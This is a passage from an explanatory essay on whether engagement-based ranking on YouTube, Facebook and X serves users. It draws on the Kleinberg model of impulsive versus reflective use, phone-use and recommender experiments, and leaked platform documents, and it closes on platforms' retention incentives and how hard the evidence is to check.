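The result depends on how much weight the platform gives to future visits. If each visit counts for 99% as much as the one before it, the exploratory policy reduces engagement by 0.12% and increases the benefit to users by 53.4%. If only the current visit counts, the policy reduces engagement by 10.6% and increases the benefit by 29.3%.

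The trade is so uneven because engagement counts a choice once, however much the person values it. When two popular items are on offer, people already choose something on about 84% of visits, so showing niche items to an enthusiast can raise that person's rate to 100% at most. But if one person in 100 values niche items at 99, showing them to that person raises the average benefit across all users by about 1, from a starting level of about 1.86.

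These percentages come from a deliberately simple model and depend on its assumption that leaving without choosing anything has an average value of zero. In simulations where the platform starts with less information about people's tastes, Besbes and colleagues find the same conflict between engagement and benefit when few people enjoy niche items. Their result is fairly encouraging for platforms because it suggests that they might make a large improvement for users while losing very little engagement.

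### Engagement and quality often go together

One objection is that people mostly click on, watch and share things they like. There is good evidence that engagement ranking keeps people coming back. Cunningham reports that in experiments, feeds ranked by engagement typically have 1% to 9% more daily users in the long term than unranked feeds, and that people spend at least 10% more time on them. In three-month experiments at Meta in 2020, switching to a newest-first feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram.

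These results look like the top row of the table if returning to a platform is a sign that people benefit from it. But people sometimes act against their own wishes, and they may be doing so when they return.

Direct measures of quality are less favourable. In 2019 a data scientist at Facebook found that posts with low scores on the company's internal quality measure had significantly higher predicted engagement. Cunningham warns that such findings are hard to interpret. If a feed already demotes low-quality posts, those that still appear will have unusually high engagement. Quality and engagement could then be negatively correlated among the posts people see, even if they were unrelated in the whole pool. The leaked analysis doesn't make clear which set of posts it covered.

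Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study of 715 X users, which found that people were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with. This weakens the idea that engagement signals approval, though a post that someone disagrees with can still be good.

Engagement can be positively related to retention while being negatively related to quality. Cunningham thinks this is usually the case, and that platforms can often improve retention by adding measures of quality to the score. An entertaining post may bring people back even if it is misleading, but an equally entertaining post that was also accurate might bring back more.

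The objection is also stronger for some kinds of content than for others. People can judge a joke or a picture on the spot, so their immediate reaction reflects most of its value. But they usually can't tell whether a medical claim is accurate when they react to it. Cunningham compares this to selling apples only by their looks, which would eventually leave shoppers with beautiful apples that have little taste. The same formula could therefore work well for comedy and badly for health news in a single feed.

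### Can a ranker avoid editorial judgement?

Some people see this indifference as a virtue. A company that scores posts for truth or quality has to decide what is true or good, and its mistakes affect everyone who uses the platform. An engagement ranker applies the same formula to every post and leaves that judgment to users. According to Cunningham, engineers often argue that people's engagement reveals their preferences and that judging quality for them is paternalistic.

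Companies also have practical reasons to avoid such judgements. After critics attacked Facebook in 2016 for using human judgement to choose "trending" topics, the company replaced many projects that relied on it with automatic systems. In 2020 it told engineers working on the news feed to avoid words such as "trust", "quality" and "authority", and to refer only to what users preferred.

But choosing the weights is also a judgement about what should reach people. When Twitter weighted replies far more heavily than likes, it favoured posts that started arguments over posts that people quietly enjoyed, whatever its engineers intended. X later narrowed the gap, which favoured a different mix. Neither decision required anyone to read the posts it affected.

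Companies sometimes judge content indirectly, by how people share it. Cunningham describes platforms that demote posts with certain sharing patterns because those patterns are common among posts containing misinformation or hate speech. Using the patterns as one input to a classifier for the content itself would be more accurate, but platforms avoid this partly because they don't want people to see them as judges of content. A harmless post that spreads the same way can therefore lose reach too.

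The objection is still right that the alternatives have a drawback. An explicit quality score gives a company more direct power over which claims people see, and classifiers make errors. Asking users to judge quality doesn't fully avoid the problem, because people often rate misinformation as "informative", as Cunningham notes.

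## Do clicks and viewing time show what people want?

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose, and call the result revealed preference. Stated preference is what people say they want when asked. The usual defence of engagement ranking, which relies on revealed preference, is that people click on and watch what they like, so a feed that gets more use must be making its users happier.

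Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told a Los Angeles jury in February 2026 that his "basic assumption" is that "if something is valuable, people will use it more" (Fortune, 2026). The trial was over whether social media platforms are addictive. The plaintiff's lawyer showed jurors internal milestones in which the average user's time on Instagram would rise from 40 minutes a day in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg replied that time spent was a "proxy" for whether people find the platform valuable, according to the Daily Journal. He also said that something bad for people might keep them on Instagram longer at first, but that they will stop using it over time if they aren't happy (Mashable, 2026).

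Evidence from shopping supports the defence of engagement ranking. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who found that personalised rankings gave shoppers much more consumer surplus (value beyond the price they pay) than showing everyone the same bestsellers, though the gains were uneven. But economists usually estimate consumer surplus from what people buy, so the result depends on the assumption that people buy what they want.

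The assumption that people's choices show what they want is weaker for a feed, where a choice can be just a failure to stop scrolling. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues point out in *The Inversion Problem* (2023) that a recommender system predicts clicks, while the people who build it hope to learn what users prefer.

### A user with two minds

Suppose a party guest absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to introduce a mathematical model of a feed. Like the host, the platform in their model wants its users to be happy and isn't trying to make money from them. But it can observe only how long they stay, so it treats longer sessions as better.

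The user sees one item after another. Two decision-makers share control: an impulsive "system 1", which reacts only to the item in front of it, and a reflective "system 2", which thinks ahead. Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever the person would otherwise do with the time that one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants another.
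- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave.

Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its span. They treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences.

As long as system 2 wants more, the person stays, regardless of what system 1 does. System 2 has a 1 − q chance of being satisfied after each item, so this part of the session lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item brings a net benefit of v − W.

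After that, further items are worth nothing to system 2, but each still costs W in lost time. The person can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. The chance of seeing at least one unwanted item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on. Adding these up gives an average of p/(1 − p) unwanted items. The averages for a whole session are therefore:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

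net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It can't control what happens once system 1 takes over, but it knows roughly how a visit tends to turn out. If the expected net benefit is negative, the person stays away, so the session length is zero.

If p is zero, Zuckerberg's assumption holds. With v at 1.5 and W at 1, raising q from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles both the average session, from 10 items to 20, and the net benefit, from 5 to 10.

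### Sessions get longer until the user quits

If v stays at 1.5, W at 1 and q at 0.9, and only the moreishness changes, the person always gets an average of 10 wanted items per visit.

| p | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 (five sixths) | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 5.7 if the person came | 0, because the person quits | −0.7 if the person came |

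An engineer who moved the feed from the second row to the third would see sessions grow by 27% and would probably report a success, even though the benefit to the user had fallen by three quarters. If the engineer went a little further, engagement would collapse. This would baffle the company, because every previous step in the same direction had worked. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this collapse to people going "cold turkey" and deleting their accounts after using them heavily.

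They prove that when only p changes, sessions are longest where the net benefit reaches zero. The feed that scores best on the company's own measure then leaves people no better off than if they had never opened it.

In the model, therefore, people eventually leave a platform that makes them worse off, as Zuckerberg says. But if they stay, that shows only that they aren't worse off. At p = 0.8 the person comes back as reliably as at p = 0 but gets a fifth of the benefit. Retention (whether users keep coming back over weeks or months) is a better guide when users differ. Someone with better things to do, and so a W of 1.2, would quit at a p of about 0.71. If a company's sessions grow longer while its number of users falls, it has reason to suspect that its content is becoming more moreish rather than more valuable.

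The size of the loss depends on the assumption that unwanted items are worth nothing. If the person got some pleasure from them, say 0.5 per item, the net benefit at p = 0.8 would be 3 instead of 1, and the person wouldn't quit until p reached about 0.91. Sessions would still lengthen as the benefit fell, but the loss would be smaller.

### When longer sessions do mean happier users

A real platform can't set p, q and v directly. It chooses features it can observe, such as topic or length, and each choice brings some combination of the three. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the set of combinations that the available content offers. In mathematics, a manifold is a curve, a surface or a similar shape in more dimensions. Whether engagement is a good guide to what people want depends on the shape of this set and on where the platform is within it.

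For example, funnier videos may be both harder to stop watching and more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p, and the other numbers stay the same. The net benefit then rises from 5 at p = 0 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5. It falls to 4.2 at p = 0.8 and reaches zero at a p of about 0.9, when the average session is almost 19 items long. Increasing engagement therefore helps the user up to p = 0.5 and hurts beyond it, but session lengths alone don't show where that turning point is.

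Engagement can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse. For example, one set of repair videos might solve a problem in 10 items worth 1.5 each, while another spreads the same advice over 20 items worth 1.1 each. With W at 1 and p at zero, the padded set doubles the session and cuts the net benefit from 5 to 2. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the feed with the longest sessions can be worse for the user than the best one available only if its content is more moreish, or if it holds system 2's interest for longer while giving less value per item.

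They also prove that maximising engagement gives people nearly as much benefit as possible if none of the content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. In their analogy, a host can safely keep refilling a bowl of salad.

The same feature can therefore help on one feed and hurt on another. A reminder to take a break acts like an item with little value and little pull, and it leaves system 2's appetite unchanged. Suppose a feed replaces one item in ten with a reminder that has no value and no pull. If the feed's items have a pull of p = 0.8, the net benefit rises from 1 to about 1.3, but at p = 0, where nobody needed the help, it falls from 5 to about 3.9.

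Showing several thumbnails at once gives system 2 better options to choose from, but also raises the chance that one of them tempts system 1. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five does is 67%.

### Paying people to use their phones less

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured how much unwanted use there is in practice, which the model doesn't show. They ran an experiment from March to July 2020 and analysed data from 1,933 American adults with Android phones, recruited through advertisements that didn't mention phone use. An app called Phone Dashboard recorded how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. At the start, participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these six.

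A randomly chosen quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the six apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a drop of 39%. So people valued much of their time on the apps at less than $2.50 an hour. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less, and in the next three weeks for 12 minutes less. This suggests that use is partly a habit, in that using an app today increases the desire to use it later.

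A separate random draw gave 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on their apps, with changes taking effect the next day. They were not paid to use it. Their app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, and 78% still had limits strict enough to restrict their use at the end of the study. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who always did what they wanted would have no reason to pay to restrict their own future choices.

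Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total. This estimate depends on assumptions about how habits build up and fade, whereas the 22-minute figure comes directly from the experiment.

People differ widely around these averages. In the first survey, 42% said they used their phones the right amount. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A company that used total viewing time to measure what its users want would therefore be roughly right about some people and badly wrong about others. The people it was badly wrong about would also count for more in the total, because they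 spend so much unwanted time on the apps.

The apps may still do more good than harm. The brief puts the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across American social media users. By other estimates it cites, individual platforms provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus. Participants who earned the bonus reported slightly better well-being (by 0.09 standard deviations), mainly because they could concentrate better. Their happiness and anxiety didn't change detectably.

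The participants weren't typical of the country, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys helped people set their limits, which probably made the tool more effective. Short videos have also become far more popular since 2020. More importantly for engagement ranking, the experiment changed how much time people spent, not what a feed showed them. The six apps included web browsers, which people use for much besides ranked feeds. The results show that viewing time overstates what people want, but they don't identify which posts are responsible.

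### What algorithms learn from hurried choices

If people choose differently when they don't stop to think, an algorithm trained on quick choices should learn something different from one trained on careful choices. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (*Automating Automaticity*, 2023) tested this using people's tendency to favour their own group. They asked 981 people to choose four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 5 minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Others had 15 minutes and were told this was plenty of time.

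Unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested someone from their own group. Among hurried participants, the gap was 3.1 points, compared with a rate of about 18% for films recommended by outsiders. Agan and colleagues then trained one algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and used both to rank films for the same set of other participants. The algorithm trained on hurried choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than the rest, while the other placed them about 1 position higher.

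A second experiment, with 753 white men, is harder to interpret. The gap in choices was 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 points with it, and neither gap was statistically significant. Yet the algorithm trained on hurried choices again favoured the participants' own group more, by 3.3 positions compared with 1.9 for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many choices, which can reveal a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. That is possible, but averaging could also turn a chance pattern in the training data into a consistent ranking.

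They also looked for the effect on Facebook by comparing two of its algorithms. News Feed learns from how people react to posts as they scroll. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users say they think harder about those decisions. In the United States, 662 users rated how much they wanted to see posts from people near the top of their News Feed, from 1 ("can skip") to 7. Among posts that a user rated equally, those by friends of the user's own race ranked 1.19 places higher. They also checked the friend suggestions of 436 users and found no detectable difference by race. A study of 200 users in India, which looked at religion instead of race, gave similar results, though the finding for friend suggestions was less certain.

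The two algorithms differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that hasty behaviour caused the bias. A smaller set of figures fits that explanation, because users' reactions and comments were further from their stated preferences than Facebook's ranking was. Friends of the user's own race wrote 44.7% of the ten posts that users said they most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed, and 59.9% of the last ten that users had reacted to or commented on.

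If this explanation is right, some kinds of engagement are better evidence of preference than others. In another survey by Agan and colleagues, 576 adults reported giving much more thought to some online actions than to others. An algorithm that learns mostly from pauses and time spent on autoplayed videos may therefore infer users' preferences less accurately than one that learns from deliberate decisions.

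### One minute with a feed, then ten coins

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared the quick reactions and considered choices of Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from reliable sources than to posts from unreliable ones, but in the first feed they hadn't engaged with reliable sources any more than with unreliable ones.

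The study can't show how common such a gap is, because it deliberately excluded four people who didn't have one. Another 34 did, but the test was easy to meet, since it counted anyone who engaged with a low-quality post and later gave that type one coin or none. Ten coins shared equally among eight posts come to 1.25 each, so giving one coin hardly shows that a person rejected the post.

Twenty of the participants then did hour-long interviews, in which they built a feed from 15 posts for a fictional young person, such as a liberal activist or a young conservative. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that sorted the same posts by their total engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources near the top. They also mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement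 feed, so asking people what they value didn't lead to one-sided news.

Four participants built feeds much like the engagement-ranked one. Two did so on purpose, because they approached the task as a social media company would. The other two said they wanted an educational, trustworthy feed, but they couldn't put one together because they didn't know which sources were reliable.

### What people say can mislead too

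A defender of engagement ranking can reply that people asked about their ideal feed describe what they think they ought to want. They ask for careful journalism and then happily watch celebrity gossip, which is what they want on this view. A platform that followed their answers would bore them, and might impose the tastes of educated people on everyone else.

The three research groups deal with this problem with varying success. Kim and colleagues avoided labels such as "divisive" and had participants choose for a fictional person, so that nobody had to defend their own habits. But people may choose worthier news for a stranger than they would want for themselves, which could explain part of the difference between the feeds they built and the engagement-ranked one.

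Agan and colleagues didn't tell their Facebook participants that the study was about race, and none of the 50 they asked guessed it. They also argue that a wish to look unprejudiced should have distorted the answers about friend suggestions as well, where they found no bias. This argument is reasonable but not decisive. Participants rated how much they wanted to see a post, but only how familiar they were with a suggested friend, and people have less reason to be polite when rating familiarity.

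The objection applies least to the phone experiment, because it doesn't rely only on what people said. Participants set limits and kept them for weeks. They also chose to give up money for them, and the researchers carried out those choices for a small random group. These choices are revealed preferences too, and they conflict with the preferences inferred from viewing time. If someone sets a 30-minute limit on Facebook on Monday and scrolls for an hour on Tuesday, both are choices, but an engagement ranking system is trained only on the second.

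The conflict between the limits people set and their later use doesn't show which reflects what they want. The limits would have cut participants' original use by 53 minutes a day, but actual use fell by only 22, mainly because most participants could "snooze" a limit when it arrived and often did. Kleinberg and colleagues would attribute the snoozing to system 1. A defender of engagement ranking could say that people set strict limits and later find that they do want another ten minutes. Both explanations are probably true of some people some of the time, and a log of viewing time would look the same in either case.

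## Did replacing clicks with better measures solve the problem?

Until March 2012, YouTube chose which videos to recommend by how many clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to suggesting a television show because many people had landed on it briefly while changing channels. The company then made viewing time its main measure. Facebook and X have also changed what they reward, sometimes more than once. Several of these changes made old tricks less effective, but some also encouraged new ones.

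### From clicks to minutes

Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, described the problem with ranking by clicks in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a thumbnail of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer would then try another video, and the system would count every click as a success even though the viewer hadn't found the footage.

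YouTube switched measures on March 15, and views fell by about 20% in one day. YouTube's Cristos Goodrow said that just as many people kept visiting the site and that total watch time rose. Most videos with misleading thumbnails and titles began to disappear, according to Businessworld's *YouTube's Cristos Goodrow on why views are a bad metric*, though nobody has published a count. Creators lost income, and one who had quit a job to make such videos phoned Goodrow to complain that they could no longer pay the mortgage.

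Business Insider, citing AdWeek, reports that average watch time rose from one minute to four in the year to May 2012. If these are minutes per view, the fall in views explains little of the rise, because 20% fewer views would raise the average by only 25% if total viewing time stayed the same.

YouTube explained its reasons later that year in a post titled *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*. It took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and said it would also bring video makers more revenue. The company also wanted a bigger place in people's lives. Its viewers watched over 4 billion hours a month, but the average household watched several hours of television every day.

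YouTube's new measure covered whole sessions, so a video benefited if people watched others after it. Some creators had already shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of them, while others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that both tactics could fail.

Ranking by watch time penalises a false promise only if viewers discover it early and leave. A video that obviously lacks what its title promised loses them within seconds. But a video that promises to reveal a celebrity's secret in the tenth minute may hold many of them for nine minutes, even if there is no secret. In a September 2026 interview that PPC Land summarises, Todd Beaupré, YouTube's senior director of growth and discovery, described a viewer who keeps waiting for a payoff that never comes, and said YouTube doesn't want to assume "that all time is valuable".

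*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company also said watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. People may watch these to the end without having been misled.

### Asking viewers for stars

A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged partly by surveying people.

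Goodrow explained the surveys in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post for YouTube. The company asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most people never answer, so a model trained on the answers YouTube does get predicts everyone else's. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

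Suppose 100 people watch a ten-minute repair guide to the end, and 80 of them would give it at least four stars. Another 100 people each watch 20 minutes of the video about the celebrity's secret, and 30 would rate it that highly. The celebrity video has twice as much watch time (2,000 minutes against 1,000), but the repair guide has more valued watch time (800 minutes against 600).

This correction is only as good as the predicted ratings. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which were already using surveys about individual posts or videos. One unnamed platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, which means they accounted for only about 4% of the variation in those answers. Such predictions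 are a poor guide to whether one person will like one video, though they can still shift the average quality of what millions of people see.

Ratings also depend on who is watching. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that the five latest videos from Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had over 30 times as many likes as dislikes. People who choose to watch such a channel mostly approve of it. Hostile viewers can distort ratings in the other direction. In December 2018, many viewers disliked YouTube's own year-in-review video to protest its policies for creators.

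Surveys are harder to manipulate than like buttons because the platform randomly chooses whom to ask, but a survey of a channel's fans still measures only fans' opinions.

### The 70% fall in borderline viewing

Goodrow acknowledged in the 2021 post that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it. For such videos, the company judges the content as well as the viewer's response. Evaluators around the world follow public guidelines to assess whether a video is misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, and doctors help with health topics. A model trained on their decisions then assesses every video on YouTube. In 2019, the company began demoting "borderline" videos, those that come close to breaking its rules without doing so, in recommendations.

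The company says this led to a 70% drop in watch time. That figure covers only American viewers who were recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to, so it leaves out viewing through subscriptions, searches and links from other sites. If those recommendations had supplied half of all borderline viewing, for example, a 70% cut would have reduced the total by 35%, or less if some people found the videos another way.

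The 70% figure also depends on YouTube's own decisions about which videos are borderline. If the company used the same classifier to demote videos and to measure the result, the figure would exclude any harmful videos the classifier missed.

According to a YouTube fact sheet, the changes had reached every market by March 2021. The company's goal was to keep recommendation-driven views of borderline content below 0.5% of all views. Meeting that goal would still allow up to 5 million such views in every billion.

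Goodrow also wrote that YouTube had seen no evidence that borderline videos were more engaging than others on average. People upload far more flat-earth videos than videos saying the Earth is round, but the flat-earth ones get far fewer views each. This is weak evidence about what an engagement ranker would do, because a ranker picks the few flat-earth videos that a particular person is likely to watch, not the average one. Also, by 2021 YouTube had been demoting these videos for two years.

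Mark Zuckerberg had reached a different conclusion in 2018. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues quote him as saying that people engage more with content as it gets closer to the limit of what Facebook's rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Both companies may be right, because the content near Facebook's limits includes near-nudity and insults as well as false claims.

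### Facebook penalises clickbait, then rewards comments

Facebook's first measure against clickbait worked somewhat like watch time. In August 2014 the company announced that it would consider how long people stayed away from Facebook after clicking on a link, because someone who returns within seconds has probably not found what the headline promised. It also compared clicks with likes, comments and shares. If many people clicked on an article but few reacted to it, the article probably didn't live up to its headline.

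In 2016 Facebook added a classifier that identified phrases typical of clickbait. Facebook trained it on tens of thousands of headlines that staff had sorted by whether they withheld key information or exaggerated. In December 2017 it also began demoting engagement bait, such as posts that told people to tag a friend or vote with a reaction.

Less than a month later, Facebook made comments count for much more in its ranking. Zuckerberg announced in January 2018 that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. Leaked documents reported by The Wall Street Journal in September 2021 showed that the internal point system gave a like 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without added text 5, and a "significant" comment 30. They also showed that managers had worried that comments and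 original posts were declining, so the company had a commercial reason for the change too.

An interaction earned the same points whether or not it was friendly. According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts, and that the new approach was having unhealthy effects on politics and news. They also recorded a Polish political party's estimate that the change had led it to make 80% of its posts negative, up from half. The incentive the party described was real, though its staff may well prefer to blame an algorithm for their own choices.

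The Washington Post reported in October 2021, also from leaked documents, that the angry-face reaction was one of the reactions worth five likes in Facebook's ranking. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook cut the reaction's weight to zero in September 2020, and its researchers found that people then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content but were just as active as before.

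Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues report that a 2020 internal Facebook analysis of user surveys found that users were more likely to rate a post "bad for the world" if it was among the 1% or 2% that reached the most people. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts.

Twitter's 2023 formula strongly favoured replies and was similar to the one Facebook adopted in 2018. CSMaP cites a former Facebook data scientist who compared the two sets of weights.

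### X's labels for engagement bait

X's early measures in 2026 dealt with what creators earned. According to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm*, the company stopped counting replies towards creators' share of revenue to break up "reply rings" and spam farms. Its July rule against soliciting engagement, such as posting "I'll follow everyone who replies", applies from the third attempt. Hutchinson reports that X also refers these accounts to its policy team for suspension.

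Neither rule changes how the feed ranks a post, but the engagement-bait labels described earlier may, by cancelling a post's points for predicted replies. The commentator who found them studies each public release with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. X added the labels on November 19 but left them switched off. The December release checks for them on the top 200 candidate posts each time the system builds a feed. Grok can attach one to a post from an account of any size, and similar labels exist for shares and clicks. The public code still doesn't confirm that any post has lost points.

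If the labels work as described, their effect could be large. In the earlier example of two posts about a tax rule, predicted replies added 0.300 to the provocative post's score. Without them, its score would fall from 0.246 to −0.054, below the careful post's 0.133.

But the label might not apply to that post. It is meant for posts that push people to reply, and a post that calls the rule's supporters idiots can draw replies without asking for them. If Grok recognises only explicit requests for replies, the label could give creators a reason to provoke people instead.

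Labels can also be wrong. X has had to narrow a related set of labels for spam replies because they could flag authors who quickly answered people replying to them. Another penalty, which X has written but not switched on, would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post got more than seven reposts for every 100 likes. X calls this signal "negativity", but an appeal to find a missing child might well get as many reposts per like.

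The audit of X's feed that 404 Media reported in August came before the labels, so it can't show whether they help.

### Do companies want anything beyond attention?

YouTube now tells creators that its recommendation system aims to help people find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". In the September interview, Beaupré said the company judges long-term value by whether people return and feel that YouTube was worth their time.

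A company can sincerely hold such a goal and still rank videos mostly by predicted engagement, because it uses different measures for different decisions. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues distinguish four levels:

| Decision | Typical measures |
|---|---|
| Setting goals for the whole company or a team | Daily users, revenue, views of content that breaks the rules |
| Judging a team's work over 6 to 12 months | Changes in views, daily users and quality, compared with users who didn't get the team's new features |
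| Deciding whether to launch one change, usually after 1 to 2 weeks | Changes in clicks, views and quality |
| Ranking posts for one person | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

Cunningham argues in the Integrity Institute essay that the people in charge care most about long-run retention and would give up a lot of engagement for a small rise in it, even though individual teams often have short-run engagement targets. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, companies often tie employees' performance measures and incentives closely to engagement. Employees rewarded for this quarter's clicks have little reason to build for retention gains that might take two years to measure.

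Retention does give a company a selfish reason to fight clickbait. People who keep finding that headlines were false will expect less of their next visit and may open the app less often. The misleading post still gets its click, and the missed visits mainly reduce the readership of later posts, so the author can ignore a loss that the platform bears in full.

In one test, Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality adjustments. The biggest effect came from removing the penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues take the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Random assignment makes this result unusually good evidence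 that clickbait drives people away. But Facebook removed several adjustments at once, so the result doesn't completely isolate the effect of clickbait.

YouTube saw the same reversal when it demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. An engineer who had to decide after two weeks would probably have cancelled the change. Goodrow's 2021 post appears to describe the same test but mentions only the later gain, of 0.5% over two and a half months.

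### Why retention is hard to use

A harmful change can look good at first. Suppose, using invented numbers, that more clickbait makes each user 0.4% more active but lowers the share of users who stay each month from 99% to 98.9%. For almost four months, total activity is higher than it would have been without the extra clickbait. After two years, it is about 2% lower.

A company needs many people to detect a difference that small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 99% to 98.9% in one month, at the usual standard of statistical significance, it would need about 160,000 people in each of two groups. For a drop a tenth as large, it would need about 16 million in each.

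A company that tests one change to its ranking formula learns about only that change. A formula with 20 weights, each with five possible values, has about 95 trillion versions. Cunningham (2023), in *Experiment Interpretation and Extrapolation*, notes that companies can't run experiments on trillions of alternatives, so they make most decisions by intuition and use experiments to confirm them.

Records of past behaviour are easier to study, but they can mislead. People who write many comments may come back more often because they were enthusiastic to begin with. If so, showing everyone posts that attract comments wouldn't raise retention.

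In practice, companies look for kinds of engagement that seem to correlate with retention. In a workshop that Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues describe, participants generally thought the most valuable actions were deliberate or effortful ones, such as bookmarking a post, following its author or writing a long comment. This may be true on average, but people also write long comments when they are angry, and Facebook had already given extra points for significant comments in 2018.

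### What retention doesn't correct

Ranking for retention works best against content that disappoints people. Cunningham distinguishes this from "sensitive" content, such as nudity, bad language, hate speech and partisan speech, which tends to attract users and bring them back. Platforms that asked users about sensitive content were often disappointed to learn that users felt fairly positive about it. A company that cared only about retention would therefore have good reason to demote a fake miracle cure that readers see through, but little reason to demote one they go on believing in, or an insult to the other party that they enjoy.

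Habit, which played a part in the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, can raise retention as well. Someone who opens an app every morning without thinking counts as retained, just like someone who looks forward to it. People may also stay because their friends or customers are there.

Surveys could help separate habit from satisfaction, but YouTube doesn't say how much weight it gives survey ratings when they conflict with viewing time. In June 2026, YouTube replaced the dislike button on Shorts, its feed of short videos, with a heart, so viewers have one less way to express disapproval there.

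### What outsiders can check

YouTube itself supplied the figures for its changes, including the 20% fall in views, the 70% fall in borderline viewing and the results of the tabloid test. They may well be accurate, and the fall in views was not flattering, but YouTube hasn't released the data others would need to reproduce them. PPC Land points out that the September interview came with no supporting data and that a YouTube employee asked the questions.

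Even careful readers can overinterpret such statements. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues cite Goodrow's 2021 post as evidence that switching to watch time increased long-run retention. The post reports the fall in views and explains why YouTube thought the change was worthwhile, but gives no result for retention.

The evidence on Facebook is stronger in one respect. Its researchers wrote many of the documents for colleagues rather than the public, and they recorded failures that a press release would probably have left out. But outsiders have only the documents that someone chose to leak, and Facebook's situation has changed since 2021.

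X gives outsiders more to examine. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that an update released in August 2026 lets users check whether X has restricted their posts. X's published code also shows which kinds of engagement earn points. But the code doesn't show whether people are glad they used the feed, or whether those who weren't have stopped coming back. Only X has the records needed to measure retention, and it would have to ask users whether they were glad they used the feed.

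## What do publishers and creators make when attention is rewarded?

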